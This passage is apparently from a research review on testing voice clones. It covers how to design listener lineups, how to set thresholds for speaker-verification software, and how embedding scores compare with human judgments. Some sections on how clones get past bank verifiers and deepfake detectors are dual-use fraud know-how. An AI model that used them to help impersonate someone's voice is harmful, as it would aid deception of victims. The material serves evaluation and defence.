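| Nine | 15 s | 45% | 48% | 87% | 1.15 | 1.2 |
| Nine | 30 s | 32% | 59% | 85% | 0.79 | 0.8 |
| Nine | 60 s | 37% | 59% | 83% | 1.28 | 1.0 |
| Six | 15 s | 36% | 58% | 78% | 1.42 | 0.8 |
| Six | 30 s | 33% | 51% | 82% | 0.71 | 0.6 |
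| Six | 60 s | 46% | 46% | 82% | 1.34 | 1.0 |

Across all three lengths, 38% of listeners picked the target from the nine-voice lineups that contained him, and 85% picked an innocent man from those that did not. For the six-voice lineups, the figures were 38% and 81%.

As in Smith and colleagues' analysis, the published d′ values leave out anyone who picked a foil when the target was present. The last column is calculated from the raw counts and includes everyone, with the same adjustment for the number of voices. By that measure, 15-second clips did slightly better than 60-second ones in the first experiment and slightly worse in the second.

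Pautz and colleagues found evidence that listeners could tell the target from an innocent man with 15-second and 60-second clips, but not with 30-second clips. They concluded that 30 seconds is a poor compromise. But direct comparisons between the lengths found no reliable differences. Scores can be clearly above zero at one length and not at another without differing reliably from each other. Even if clip length had no effect, the same length would come last in both experiments one time in three. In conference slides from the previous December, *The effect of voice sample duration and lineup size*, Pautz, Smith and colleagues (2022) had concluded that police could safely shorten the clips to 30 seconds or even 15.

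The evidence that 15-second clips work as well as 60-second clips is stronger, but not conclusive. With the two experiments combined, 40% of listeners picked the target from 15-second clips and 41% from 60-second clips. Each figure comes from about 90 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 15 points worse to 13 points better for the shorter clips. The article calls performance at the two lengths "statistically equivalent", but the data don't rule out a sizable loss. The police have a practical reason to accept that risk, because finding 60 seconds of usable speech in each of nine interviews takes a lot of work.

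### Why shorter clips might not hurt

A longer clip gives the listener more information about a voice, but Pautz and colleagues suggested that it might not help because it also disrupts the memory of the original voice more. Nine 60-second clips take nine minutes to play, and every foil is a similar voice that can interfere with that memory.

They also drew on temporal-ratio models, in which two memories are easier to tell apart when one is much older than the other. When the last of nine 15-second clips ends, the lineup began 2.25 minutes ago and the original voice stopped 7.25 minutes ago, about 3.2 times as long ago. With 60-second clips, the times are 9 and 14 minutes, a ratio of about 1.6. Short clips should therefore keep the original voice more distinct from the lineup. But shortening every clip equally leaves the ratios between the lineup voices unchanged, so it should not make those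 voices more distinct from one another, although the researchers proposed that it would.

On this account, 15-second clips cause little interference, 60-second clips carry a lot of information, and 30-second clips have too little of either advantage. That could explain a dip in accuracy at 30 seconds, but the researchers had predicted that shorter clips would be better and proposed this explanation only after seeing the results. The link between listeners' confidence and their accuracy was also inconsistent, appearing only for 60-second clips in the first experiment and only for 15-second clips in the second. Chance is a simpler explanation for both patterns.

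Interference should matter less in a clone test whose listeners already know the target well.

### Six voices or nine

Listeners in Pautz and colleagues' study were no more accurate with six voices than with nine, although they rated the smaller lineup as slightly easier. The researchers had expected six to be easier because listeners would have less to attend to. The lineups differed in more than size. The researchers made the six-voice lineups by dropping the three voices least similar to the target, so the remaining foils were harder to reject. This probably had little effect, since in the one group whose similarity scores appear in the slides, the three dropped voices were almost as similar to the target as the least similar voice that stayed. *Improving Voice Identification Procedures Experimental Data, 2019-2024*, a record of the larger project, also reports preliminary results in which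 the similarity of the foils made no difference to performance.

The researchers nevertheless recommended keeping nine voices to protect innocent suspects. If wrong picks in target-absent lineups are spread equally across the voices, an innocent suspect has a 9.5% chance of being picked from nine voices and a 13.5% chance from six. Listeners picked guilty suspects 38% of the time with either number of voices, so a pick from nine is better evidence of guilt. The researchers also argued that listeners were readier to pick someone from six voices, but this argument is weak because the two response criteria, −0.15 and −0.12, did not differ reliably.

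A clone test has no innocent suspect, so the case for nine voices is weaker. In the earlier signal detection example with ordinary foils, reducing the lineup from nine voices to six raises relative acceptance only from 0.52 to 0.56. The choice of foils had a far larger effect. If suitable foils are scarce, a researcher can reasonably use six voices and include more targets instead, provided every lineup in the study is the same size. If half the foils are human and half are cloned, the number of foils must be even, so seven voices would work better than six.

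### Early and late positions

The target's position in the lineup mattered more than the length of the clips or the number of voices. Listeners were almost twice as likely to pick the target when he came early (third of nine or second of six) as when he came late (seventh of nine or fifth of six). Pautz and colleagues suggest that listeners pay less attention as the lineup goes on, or that the earlier voices interfere with the later ones.

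Position seems to have a different effect in lineups of faces. In *Lineup position affects guessing-based selection but not culprit-presence detection*, Mayer, Bell and colleagues (2024) showed photo lineups to more than 5,000 people, with suspects in every possible position. People who were guessing favored the first photo, but position didn't affect how well people detected the culprit. A preference for the first position can't explain the results for voices, because Pautz and colleagues never put the target first. Voices may also differ from photos because listeners can't glance back at them.

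Earlier Swedish research found that when a lineup didn't include the target, listeners were more likely to wrongly pick a voice played late. This seems to conflict with the finding that listeners identify the target more often when it plays early. Both could be true if listeners recognize early voices better but tend to pick a voice they heard recently when they recognize nobody. Researchers could check this by comparing how often listeners pick the target at each position with how often they pick a foil there.

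Shuffling the voices in a clone test prevents a consistent bias, but in a small study the clone could still come late in the lineup more often than the real voice. Balancing the positions exactly is safer. With 99 listeners for each version of a nine-voice lineup, the designated voice can appear 11 times in each position.

Researchers must also decide whether listeners may replay the clips. The project's preliminary results suggest that listeners pick the target more accurately when they hear each voice only once. A single hearing is closer to a phone call, although someone who receives a fake voicemail can play it again.

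### What longer clips did to judgments of clones

All these experiments used real voices. The best evidence on clip length with cloned voices comes from Barrington and colleagues, whose clips ranged from 0.9 to 53 seconds and averaged 5.4 seconds. They estimated the effect of length with regression models, controlling for other factors, including whether the speech was scripted.

In the identity experiment, listeners answered "same person" more often when pairs of clips from one speaker were longer. Increasing the length by the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of clip lengths) multiplied the odds of a "same" answer by about 1.7, which would raise a clone's acceptance rate from 83% to about 89%. In the realness experiment, a similar increase multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.17, which would raise a detection rate of 61% to about 65%.

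Longer clips may make a clone sound both more like the target and more artificial. They give the listener more chances to notice the pitch, accent and timbre it shares with the target, but also any odd pauses or flat phrases.

The regressions don't show whether longer clips helped the clones in particular. The identity model estimated one effect of length for real and cloned pairs together, and that effect may have come mostly from the real pairs. It also left out pairs of different speakers, so longer clips may have made listeners more likely to say "same" without making them better at recognizing voices. The realness model also estimated one effect for real and cloned clips together, so listeners may have improved mainly at recognizing real speech.

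Listeners also answered "same" more often for scripted speech than for unscripted speech, according to the article's text. The labels in its tables for both experiments imply the opposite, but they are probably reversed. If the text is right, unscripted speech cut the odds of a "same" answer by about 74% for clips of the same length, a larger effect than replacing a real clip with a clone. The reason may be that people sound more consistent when they read isolated sentences aloud than when they answer spontaneously.

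But the effects of script and length were hard to separate with a model, because there were few long scripted clips or short unscripted ones. The scripted clips were single sentences, while speakers answering open-ended questions had been asked to talk for about 30 seconds.

Barrington and colleagues tried to separate the effects of length and script in a follow-up with 25 new clips and 30 new listeners. They added longer scripted clips, shorter unscripted ones, and clips in which someone read a question aloud and then answered it. Median accuracy at telling real voices from AI was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for the combination. Longer clips were also easier to judge. But when the researchers put both factors into one model, neither effect was statistically significant, probably because length and script were still correlated. Listeners judged only whether the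 voices were real, so the results don't show whether length or script changes how often people accept a clone as the target.

### What a transcript leaves out

For unscripted answers, Barrington and colleagues transcribed the recording with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, then had ElevenLabs speak the text in the cloned voice. This adds another complication, because a transcript preserves most of the words but not the speed, the pitch, or where the speaker paused to think. Automatic transcription may also drop an "um" or tidy up a false start. The text-to-speech system then has to supply new timing and intonation, and may make a rambling answer sound as if it were being read aloud.

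A clone made from a transcript of the real clip can differ from that clip because the software copied the voice badly or because the transcript lost the speaker's manner. To find out which matters more, the researcher can record the target reading the transcript aloud. If listeners picked the target's spontaneous recording 70% of the time, the reading 55% and the clone 53%, most of the 17-point gap between the spontaneous recording and the clone would come from turning conversation into read text. If they picked the reading 69% of the time instead, most of the gap would come from the software's copying of the voice.

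Voice conversion avoids the transcript, but the timing and hesitations then come from the source speaker instead of the target.

### Choosing the clips for a clone test

Clip length should be an experimental factor, because a single length can give a misleading picture of the clone. Consider these invented results:

| Clip length | Real voice picked | Clone picked | Soundalike picked | Relative acceptance |
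|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 40% | 36% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 40 seconds | 75% | 50% | 10% | 0.62 |

When the clips are longer, more listeners pick the clone, but the real voice's pick rate rises much more, so the clone is a worse substitute for the real voice.

Reasonable lengths would be 3, 15 and 40 seconds. Three seconds is enough for "Hi, it's me, I've lost my phone." Paver and McDougall (2026) are using lineup clips of about that length in an experiment on voice quality. Fifteen seconds allows comparison with research on police lineups. Forty seconds is realistic for a recorded message, since the fake Biden call was that long. A listener could take one nine-voice lineup at each length, with a different target each time, and hear less than nine minutes of speech in total. The cloning software should get the same amount of audio for every clip length, or the longer clips might come from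 better clones.

Researchers should cut the short clips from the long ones. If the software generates a three-second clip separately, that clip may happen to be a better or worse imitation, and researchers could mistake that difference for an effect of length.

Clips of equal length can contain different amounts of speech. Pautz and colleagues put a second of silence between the fragments in their clips. If each fragment lasted two seconds, a 15-second clip would contain about ten seconds of talking. The researcher should therefore match the clips on net speech, the time someone spends speaking. Net speech also matters if software will score the clips. *Collection and Analysis of Multi-Condition Audio Recordings* describes tests in which speaker recognition became gradually less accurate as net speech decreased, with a tipping point at ten seconds.

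When everyone reads the same text, the clips can't all be exactly the same length without changing how people talk. In Legge and colleagues' recordings, the time the women took to read the same passage had a standard deviation of about 13% of the average. Speeding up the slow readers would remove part of what distinguishes their voices. It is better to keep the natural speeds, choose foils who read at similar rates, and report the net speech for each clip.

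The lineup clips should not repeat words from the recording that listeners use to learn the target's voice. Legge and colleagues used a different story for the test so that students could not rely on how someone had pronounced a particular word. The audio given to the cloning software should not include the test sentences either, since the lineup tests whether the software can produce the voice in new sentences.

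The study should include short and long clips of both read and spontaneous speech, so that the effects of script and length can't be confused again. With read speech, the target, the clone and the soundalike can all say the same words. With spontaneous speech, the soundalike can't improvise the target's sentences, so the researcher should have everyone talk about the same topic and use several excerpts from each person. The study should report results for the two kinds of speech separately, because a clone may pass when it reads a prepared statement but fail when it has to sound like someone thinking aloud.

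## Whether speaker verification scores can replace human listeners

Supporting a claim about a whole cloning service requires dozens of speakers and thousands of answers from listeners. Software can score that many clones overnight, so developers mostly rely on automatic speaker verification, the technology some banks use to check a caller's identity. Its scores can replace listeners only if they predict listeners' answers. When a clone is meant to fool a bank's software rather than a person, the scores measure the threat directly and don't have to predict those answers.

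### How software accepts or rejects a clone

Speaker verification software first enrolls a customer by computing a speaker embedding from a recording of their voice and storing it. When a caller later claims to be that customer, the software computes an embedding from the call and accepts the caller if its cosine similarity to the stored embedding exceeds a threshold. To test a clone, a researcher submits it in place of the call and counts how often the software accepts it.

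The researcher should set the threshold by scoring pairs of real recordings, some from one speaker and some from two, and choosing a value that accepts most of the same-speaker pairs and few of the others. A bank may choose a stricter threshold than the one that gives the equal error rate, even though it will then reject more genuine customers.

That choice can change a clone's acceptance rate enormously. Suppose that similarity scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 0.7 for the real speaker, 0.6 for the clone and 0.3 for other people:

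| Threshold | Real voice accepted | Clone accepted | Other people accepted | Relative acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 15.9% | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 2.3% | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.59 |

By setting different thresholds, one developer could truthfully report that verification software accepts 98% of these clones, and another that it accepts half. Relative acceptance also varies with the threshold, which works like a listener's response criterion. The gap in d′ between the real voice and the clone is 1 in every row, so it is safer to publish.

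The scores also depend on the network that produces the embeddings. *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scored the same Mandarin clones with five networks. For speakers with a standard accent, the average similarity between clone and original was 0.58 with ECAPA-TDNN and 0.94 with x-vector, an older network. Real clips of the same speaker averaged 0.66 and 0.95. A score of 0.58 would therefore be very low on the x-vector scale. It would also mean little without the real-voice score for comparison, since the soundalikes in Barrington and colleagues' experiment averaged 0.6 with the network used there.

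Readers can interpret an acceptance rate only if the researcher names the network and its version, gives the threshold, and reports how often the software accepts the real speaker and other people at that threshold.

### Why verification doesn't detect deepfakes

Verification software measures how close two voices are, not whether a human produced the sound, and a good clone is close to its target by design. Tang and Groh ran eleven networks on the pairs of clips their listeners had judged. Four had equal error rates below 2% on pairs of real recordings from different sessions. With a single threshold for real and cloned clips together, these four wrongly rejected at most 3.6% of the same-speaker pairs. Even if all the rejected pairs contained a clone, each network must have accepted more than 90% of the clones as the person they imitated.

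A deepfake detector classifies a clip as real or synthetic, regardless of who is speaking. The ASVspoof recordings used in the online detection games come from a series of competitions between such detectors. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes a cost measure that reflects how attacks and detectors together affect the reliability of a verification system. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which has one track for detectors alone and one for systems that must accept the right speaker while rejecting both strangers and fakes. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) reports sixteen kinds of attack in its evaluation data, including adversarial ones, in which the attacker alters the audio specifically to mislead software.

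The best detectors now make very few mistakes on this collection. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports 521 errors on 680,774 clips, and equal error rates below 1% for four other commercial detectors. Performance can be much worse on fakes unlike those in the training data. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes a combined system trained on one collection, SpoofCeleb. Its error score, which rises when it rejects customers or accepts strangers or fakes, was 0.04 on SpoofCeleb and 0.40 on ASVspoof 5. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports 0.09 on ASVspoof 5 for a system trained on ASVspoof 5 data.

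None of these error rates measures likeness. A detector may miss a synthetic voice that resembles nobody and still catch an excellent copy of the target. A clone aimed at a bank has to get past both the verifier and the detector. If the verifier accepts 95% of clones and the detector misses 1% of them, about one clone in a hundred gets through, assuming the two programs' errors are unrelated. A fraudster who can try ten different clones then has nearly a 10% chance of getting at least one through.

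### The scores developers publish

Many developers skip the threshold and publish only an average similarity. *ClonEval* (Christop, Kuczyński and Kubis, 2025) presents a public leaderboard of such averages. For each recording in a collection, the cloning system copies the voice and speaks a different sentence. A network called WavLM then produces embeddings of the recording and the clone, and the system's score is the average cosine similarity between each pair. Five openly available systems scored between 0.88 and 0.91 on audiobook recordings, and between 0.54 and 0.85 on four collections of emotional speech.

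Christop and colleagues note that most scores exceeded 0.7 and conclude that all five systems cloned the voices effectively. But the benchmark doesn't include scores for two real recordings of one speaker, or for two different people, so readers can't tell whether 0.7 is a good score. In the Mandarin study, real clips of one standard-accented speaker had an average similarity of about 0.91, measured with a network based on WavLM. If the two scales are similar, 0.7 would be a poor result. The benchmark also compares each clone with the same recording that the system copied, so a system can score higher by reproducing the sound of the room and the microphone.

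The case for the leaderboard is that anyone can check its scores. A developer can score an unreleased model privately and publish only the audio, and an outsider can recompute the score from it. To check a score based on human listeners, someone would have to repeat the whole experiment. Christop and colleagues say it is unclear how well WavLM's scores match human judgment, and they plan to add human ratings.

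Some researchers compare clones with real speech by calculating an equal error rate. As *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) explains, the software scores pairs of real clips from the target, and pairs of a real clip and a clone. The researcher then looks for a threshold that separates the two sets of scores. If every clone scores lower than every real clip, the error rate is 0%. If the clones score just like real clips, the threshold does no better than chance and the rate is 50%. The developer of a cloning system therefore wants a high rate, whereas the developer of a verification system wants a low one.

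### What changes a score besides the voice

Carbonneau and colleagues tested whether embeddings respond to things unrelated to identity. They took recordings by 42 English speakers, randomly split each person's clips into two groups, and treated one group as synthetic. The equal error rate was about 50% for all seven networks they tried, as it should be when both groups come from the same person.

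The researchers then put each speaker's shorter clips in one group and the longer ones in the other. The rate fell to between 30% and 39%, so the software was partly separating the clips by length. Noise had a larger effect: when they added moderate white noise (20 decibels quieter than the speech) to copies of the clips, the rate fell to between 15% and 38%. A clone that is cleaner than the phone recording it came from could score lower for the same reason, even though most people would think it sounds better.

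Changing the tonal balance, much as a treble control does, hardly affected some networks but greatly affected Resemblyzer, an openly available one. After one such change, its rate fell to 1%. The software could almost always distinguish the filtered recordings from the unfiltered ones, although the speaker and the words were identical. Matching the tonal balance again brought the rate back to about 50%.

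To address these problems, Carbonneau and colleagues recommend having the clone say the same text as the real clips, measuring the noise in both, and matching their tonal balance before scoring. It is harder to correct for what embeddings leave out. When the researchers tried to predict features of a recording from its embedding, they could recover average pitch and measures of voice quality, but not how fast the person spoke, how long their vowel-like sounds lasted or how much their pitch and loudness varied. A network needs only enough information to tell speakers apart, and timbre and pitch often suffice, but a copy also has to get the other features right.

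Carbonneau and colleagues propose a separate measure of rhythm, which compares how long the real speaker and the clone hold different speech sounds. It could detect wrong timing in a clone with the right timbre, but researchers would still have to find out how much listeners care about the difference.

### A case where embeddings and listeners disagree

*HeyGen Voice* (2026), a technical report from the video company HeyGen, gives both embedding scores and listener scores for five clones made by four systems. HeyGen's system produced two of the clones, using different settings. "Full-clone" continues the reference recording, including the sound of the room, while "voice-clone" keeps the speaker but adapts the delivery and acoustics to a picture. The embedding scores come from 331 cases. In a separate test on 245 cases, paid listeners heard two clones and ten seconds of the reference, and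 said which clone was more similar to it. HeyGen converted their choices to a scale like the one used to rank chess players, with voice-clone fixed at 1000.

| Clone | Embedding similarity to the reference | Listeners' similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| HeyGen, full-clone | 0.757 | 1144 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 0.745 | 1141 |
| HeyGen, voice-clone | 0.739 | 1000 |
| ElevenLabs v4 | 0.712 | 1060 |
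| Inworld TTS-2 | 0.567 | 1032 |

Embedding similarity and listeners' judgments agree on the top two clones but disagree about the rest. Voice-clone ranks just behind the top two by embedding similarity but last according to listeners. Inworld's clones scored far lower than voice-clone's on embedding similarity, but listeners could barely choose between them.

The disagreement arose partly because HeyGen removed background sound from the clips before computing the embeddings, while listeners heard the reference as it was, often noisy and full of echo. Voice-clone made its speakers sound like narrators recorded in a studio, so listeners may have marked it down for the acoustics or the delivery rather than the voice. The test recordings also differed. The disagreement doesn't prove that the embeddings measured identity incorrectly, but a developer who looked only at the embeddings would have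 missed it.

In another HeyGen test, users of the company's platform heard unlabeled clones of their own voices and picked one to use. Full-clone won 62% of these votes against ElevenLabs and 54% against Cartesia. Paid listeners judging strangers' voices had preferred it on similarity by almost identical margins. So people may rank cloning systems much as others do, even though they are unusual judges of their own voices.

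None of the evaluations listed in *HeyGen Voice* asked listeners whether the voice in a clip was the target speaker's. A clone can beat its rivals in every comparison and still fail to pass as that person.

### Eleven networks against 1,290 listeners

Tang and Groh's benchmark is the largest direct comparison of speaker embeddings with people's identity judgments. It contains 124,876 "same" or "different" answers about 9,800 pairs of clips. The speakers are 100 public figures from five American accent groups, with equal numbers of men and women and of younger and older people.

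Most of the pairs (8,100) contain a "morph", which blends clones of two speakers in varying proportions. On average, the share of "same" answers rose gradually, with no sudden jump, from 24% when the reference speaker contributed a tenth or less of the blend to 50% when that speaker contributed more than nine tenths.

For the ordinary pairs, the acceptance rates of 69% for the real voice, 59% for its clone and 26% for another speaker gave a relative acceptance of 0.77. Listeners also answered "same" to 27% of pairs with a clone of someone else, which allows a comparison of each voice with a wrong voice of its own kind, real or cloned:

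(0.59 − 0.27) / (0.69 − 0.26) = 0.74

Barrington and colleagues' clones did better, with a median acceptance rate of 83%, probably because each speaker's clips seem to have come from a single session. In Tang and Groh's pairs of real clips, switching to another recording of the same person lowered acceptance by 22 percentage points. Tang and Groh's clones also spoke random sentences from podcasts, while the others spoke answers the target had really given. The cloning services differed too, and one may have been better.

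### The noise ceiling

Tang and Groh tested how well each network's similarity scores predicted the share of listeners who answered "same" to each pair. Perfect prediction is impossible, because most pairs had only about ten listeners and another ten would have answered somewhat differently. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best that any prediction could do.

They found it by splitting the listeners at random into two halves and calculating the share of "same" answers to each pair in each half. The shares in the two halves had a correlation of about 0.544. Each half contains only half the answers, so a standard correction estimates the reliability of the full set:

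2 × 0.544 / (1 + 0.544) = 0.705

About 70% of the variation between pairs is therefore real, and the rest comes from which listeners judged them. Resemblyzer, the network that best predicted listeners' judgments, explained 43% of the total variation, or 61% of the most that any score could explain (0.430 / 0.705 = 0.61).

Resemblyzer agreed with the majority of listeners on 79% of pairs, while the average listener agreed with the majority of the others on 73%. Inverting the reliability formula suggests that its scores predict the judgment of a very large group of listeners about as well as the average answer of six or seven listeners would. Resemblyzer is therefore a better choice for a developer than asking two colleagues.

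But much of this success comes from telling same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs, which is the easier part. When Tang and Groh calculated the correlation within each type of pair and averaged the results, it fell from 0.66 to 0.51 for Resemblyzer and from 0.65 to 0.44 for ECAPA-TDNN. Scores vary less within a type, which lowers any correlation, but someone comparing two clones of one person has to make these harder, within-type distinctions.

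### Better verification did not mean better prediction

Resemblyzer is a mediocre verification system, with an equal error rate of 12% on real recordings from different sessions, compared with 1.5% to 1.9% for the four best networks. Yet it predicted listeners' answers at least as well as any of them. Its narrow lead over ECAPA-TDNN and a third network, TitaNet, could be due to the choice of speakers.

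A plausible explanation is that verification training makes a network ignore the differences between one person's recordings, and those differences confuse unfamiliar listeners. The best verifiers accept nearly all pairs of real recordings from one speaker, while listeners reject 31% of them, so even a network that made no errors would be a poor model of human listeners.

Resemblyzer is also the network that performed so badly after a change in tonal balance in Carbonneau and colleagues' experiment. It may predict listeners' judgments partly because both it and the listeners respond to the recording as well as the voice. If so, it could give a clone a low score for sounding slightly duller, even when no listener would think the speaker was different. Anyone who uses it should match the recordings' tonal balance first.

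The ranking changed again when the networks had to predict which different speakers sounded alike to listeners. ECAPA-TDNN was second at predicting listeners' answers across all pairs, but on this task it beat only a speech recognition network. Resemblyzer was best at both. A network good enough to score clones may therefore not be good at finding foils.

### High-scoring clones that listeners rejected

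Converting similarity scores into predicted acceptance rates requires calibration, which means fitting a line or curve to listeners' actual answers. A similarity of 0.8 doesn't by itself mean that 80% of listeners would answer "same". Tang and Groh fitted a line to the answers for pairs of real recordings, then used it to predict answers for pairs with clones and morphs.

For every network, the line fitted to real pairs was too steep for synthetic ones. With Resemblyzer, when similarity rose by 0.1, the share of "same" answers rose by about 25 percentage points for real pairs but only about 19 for synthetic pairs. So listeners accepted high-scoring synthetic voices less often than the line predicted. Its predictions explained 30% of the variation in answers to synthetic pairs, compared with 38% for a line fitted to those pairs.

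This error favors the developer because it overstates how well the highest-scoring clones imitate the speaker. The remedy is to calibrate the scores on clones that listeners have judged, preferably clones from the system being tested. Calibrating on clones from another company's system may lead to the same error.

Tang and Groh's main benchmark is limited because one commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3, made all its clones and morphs. They added a small test with a second system, CosyVoice 2, in which 152 new listeners judged 60 pairs from ten new speakers, each matched with a soundalike. The networks trained to recognize speakers again did better on average than the general-purpose ones, but ten speakers are too few to rank individual networks or to determine whether the calibration error depends on the cloning system.

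A second limitation is that the hundred most active listeners supplied 77% of all the answers, although leaving out the top twenty did not change the ranking of the networks. All the speakers were public figures speaking American English. The software's agreement with listeners varied between accent groups, and it was lowest for the same group with ten of the eleven networks. This could be chance, since each group had only 20 speakers, but it is a reason to test a scorer on the kinds of voices it will score.

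### A loss of likeness that the embeddings missed

One would expect embeddings to go wrong on accents, and Yang and colleagues tested this with 40 Mandarin speakers, half with a standard accent and half with a heavy regional one. They cloned each voice with ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice from about 20 seconds of audio. Sixty-seven native speakers then heard each original alongside its clone and rated how similar the two were from 1 to 5.

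Listeners rated the clones of accented speakers as less similar to the originals. The difference was clear for MiniMax and AnyVoice but not for ElevenLabs, whose clones got lower ratings overall. Listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially when the speaker had a heavy accent. The researchers suggest that the software weakened the accent, which made the speech clearer but less like the speaker's own.

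The embedding results depended on how the distance was calculated. In all five networks, clones were further from the originals for accented speakers than for other speakers, and the difference was statistically significant in three. But accented speakers' real clips were also further from one another. When the researchers subtracted this normal variation from the distance between original and clone, no network showed a difference between the two groups.

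Yang and colleagues conclude that embeddings can miss changes that listeners notice. That is probably right, and it fits the finding that embeddings carry little information about rhythm. However, the comparison is uneven, because the researchers adjusted the software's scores for variation in the real voice but not the listeners' ratings. They did not adjust the ratings because listeners never rated two real clips of the same speaker. If listeners had, they might have found those clips less similar for accented speakers too.

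The recordings differed in more than accent, because the accented speech came from a collection of conversations and the standard speech from one made for training text-to-speech systems. A clone generated from a transcript may lose more of a conversation than of a sentence read aloud. A stronger test would record both groups reading the same text and ask listeners about pairs of real recordings as well as clones.

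### When software beats every listener

On real voices, software can be much better than people at telling who is speaking. In *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) studied whether a judge should compare voices by ear or rely on a forensic system. They used recordings of Australian men that reproduced the conditions of a real case, in which one recording was a phone call with people talking in the background and the other was an interview in an echoing room. The 169 listeners, from Australia, North America and Spanish-speaking countries, each judged 61 pairs of clips lasting about 15 seconds.

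Listeners gave a likelihood ratio (LR), which expresses how many times more probable the recordings would be if one man had made both than if two men had. The researchers scored the answers with a standard forensic measure:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-speaker pairs]

The penalty for a likelihood ratio of 4 is 0.32 if the speakers are the same and 2.32 if they are different, so confident mistakes raise the Cllr sharply. Someone who always answers 1, meaning they can't tell, gets a Cllr of 1. The software scored 0.42, better than the best listener's 0.51. Of the 169 listeners, 104 scored 1 or worse. The software classified 87% of the pairs correctly, more than any listener.

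The comparison somewhat favoured the software, because Basu and colleagues had calibrated it on recordings made under the same conditions, while the listeners had no training or feedback. More than nine in ten listeners leaned towards "different" compared with the software, probably because the two recordings sounded so unlike each other. Calibrating the listeners' answers would have narrowed the gap between them and the software. The researchers reply that nobody calibrates judges either.

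Another 57 people saw the software's likelihood ratio for each pair before answering. They did better than those who only listened, but the best of them scored 0.43, which was no better than the software alone. Adding their own judgment to the software's result mostly made the answer worse.

This is a good argument for using software to establish who spoke on a recording, but not for using it to judge clones. Tests of clones are usually meant to find out what people would believe, including their mistakes. If most listeners would mistake a clone for the target, a program that correctly rejects it doesn't show what they would believe.

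### The risk of optimizing for the score

A measure becomes less trustworthy once developers train their systems to do well on it. In one stage of HeyGen's training, the model produced several versions of each utterance. Software scored them for intelligibility and for similarity to the target, as measured by a speaker verification network, and the model was then trained to make high-scoring versions more likely.

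A system trained like this may learn to reproduce what the network measures, such as timbre, but neglect rhythm, which the network doesn't measure. Scoring the result with a different network may not help much, because the similarity scores from Tang and Groh's six verification networks correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.96.

There is no sign that the reward backfired for HeyGen. Its full-clone setting led on embedding similarity and was level with Cartesia at the top of the listeners' ranking. HeyGen also added a later stage based on human preferences, because its automatic rewards did not cover phrasing, emphasis or emotion. But because of the reward, HeyGen's embedding scores are weaker evidence than the listeners' choices.

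Developers can also overfit to listeners. A company that repeatedly adjusts its system to please one panel in one kind of test may learn that listeners vote for studio-quality sound. This takes much longer than overfitting to a verification score, and testing with a new panel and a new question can reveal it.

### Cost, noise and drift

Software is far cheaper than human listeners for repeated tests, and it is the only practical option for a developer who wants to compare a hundred versions of a model every week. Tang and Groh computed embeddings of all their recordings with eleven networks on one laptop, using about 24 hours of processor time and an hour on its graphics chip.

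Listeners for a single evaluation might cost less than people expect. Basu and colleagues paid each participant £21 for up to two hours. At that rate, 2,400 three-minute lineups would cost about £1,260 before recruitment fees. That would provide 800 answers each about the real voice, the clone and the soundalike. Recording the speakers and finding the foils would probably cost more.

Listeners' judgments are noisy, though. Nobody in Tang and Groh's study judged the same pair twice, but 118 people judged two morphs that mixed the same two speakers in the same proportions, made from different source recordings. Each person's two answers agreed 66% of the time, while answers from two different people would be expected to agree 58% of the time. Listeners' overall tendency to answer "same" was more stable, and those who gave that answer unusually often in one half of their trials tended to do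 so in the other.

Listeners also change over the years. As people hear more cloned voices, they may become more suspicious or learn to notice different flaws, so listeners in 2026 may judge a clone differently from listeners in 2024. A saved copy of a network always gives a recording the same score, but how well its scores predict listeners' judgments can change because new cloning systems make new kinds of mistakes. Testing the same real voices and soundalikes in every round would show how much listeners' judgments had changed, and including a few old clones would show whether their attitude to synthetic speech had changed too.

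A developer can evaluate many clones at a moderate price by scoring them all with calibrated software, playing a random sample to listeners, and using the listeners' responses to correct the software's average. Suppose the software predicts 70% acceptance across 1,000 clones. In a random sample of 100, it predicts 71% but listeners accept only 60%. The software was 11 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 59%. The sample has to be random because choosing the best-scoring clones would exaggerate the correction.

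### Who is being deceived

A clone meant to fool a bank should be tested against the bank's own software, regardless of whether people find it convincing. The test should use the bank's network, threshold and deepfake detector, play the clones over a real telephone line, and allow as many attempts as a caller would get. Tang and Groh suggest that a bank could add a model trained on listeners' judgments to flag clones that the verifier accepts but people would hear as someone else. This might catch some poor clones, but the best would pass, and it could also turn away customers with a cold, since listeners often reject real recordings of the right person.

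A voter who gets a recorded message from a politician, or a new employee who gets a voicemail from an executive, may have heard the real voice only briefly. In these cases, calibrated software is useful for screening, and listeners who hear a reference clip before the lineup can provide the final score. Software is more accurate than ordinary people, but that doesn't matter here because the caller has to fool only the person who hears the message.

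Software is least able to replace listeners when the victim is a relative of the person being impersonated. No network in these studies was trained on the judgments of people who knew the speaker well, and a relative has had years to learn features that embeddings capture poorly, such as rhythm and changes in pitch. In Tang and Groh's data, the correlation between Resemblyzer's scores and listeners' judgments was 0.63 when listeners couldn't name the speaker and 0.56 when they could. That difference may be due to the smaller number of answers from people who knew the voice. The voices they knew were also those of celebrities, and recognizing a celebrity is a weak substitute for knowing a parent.

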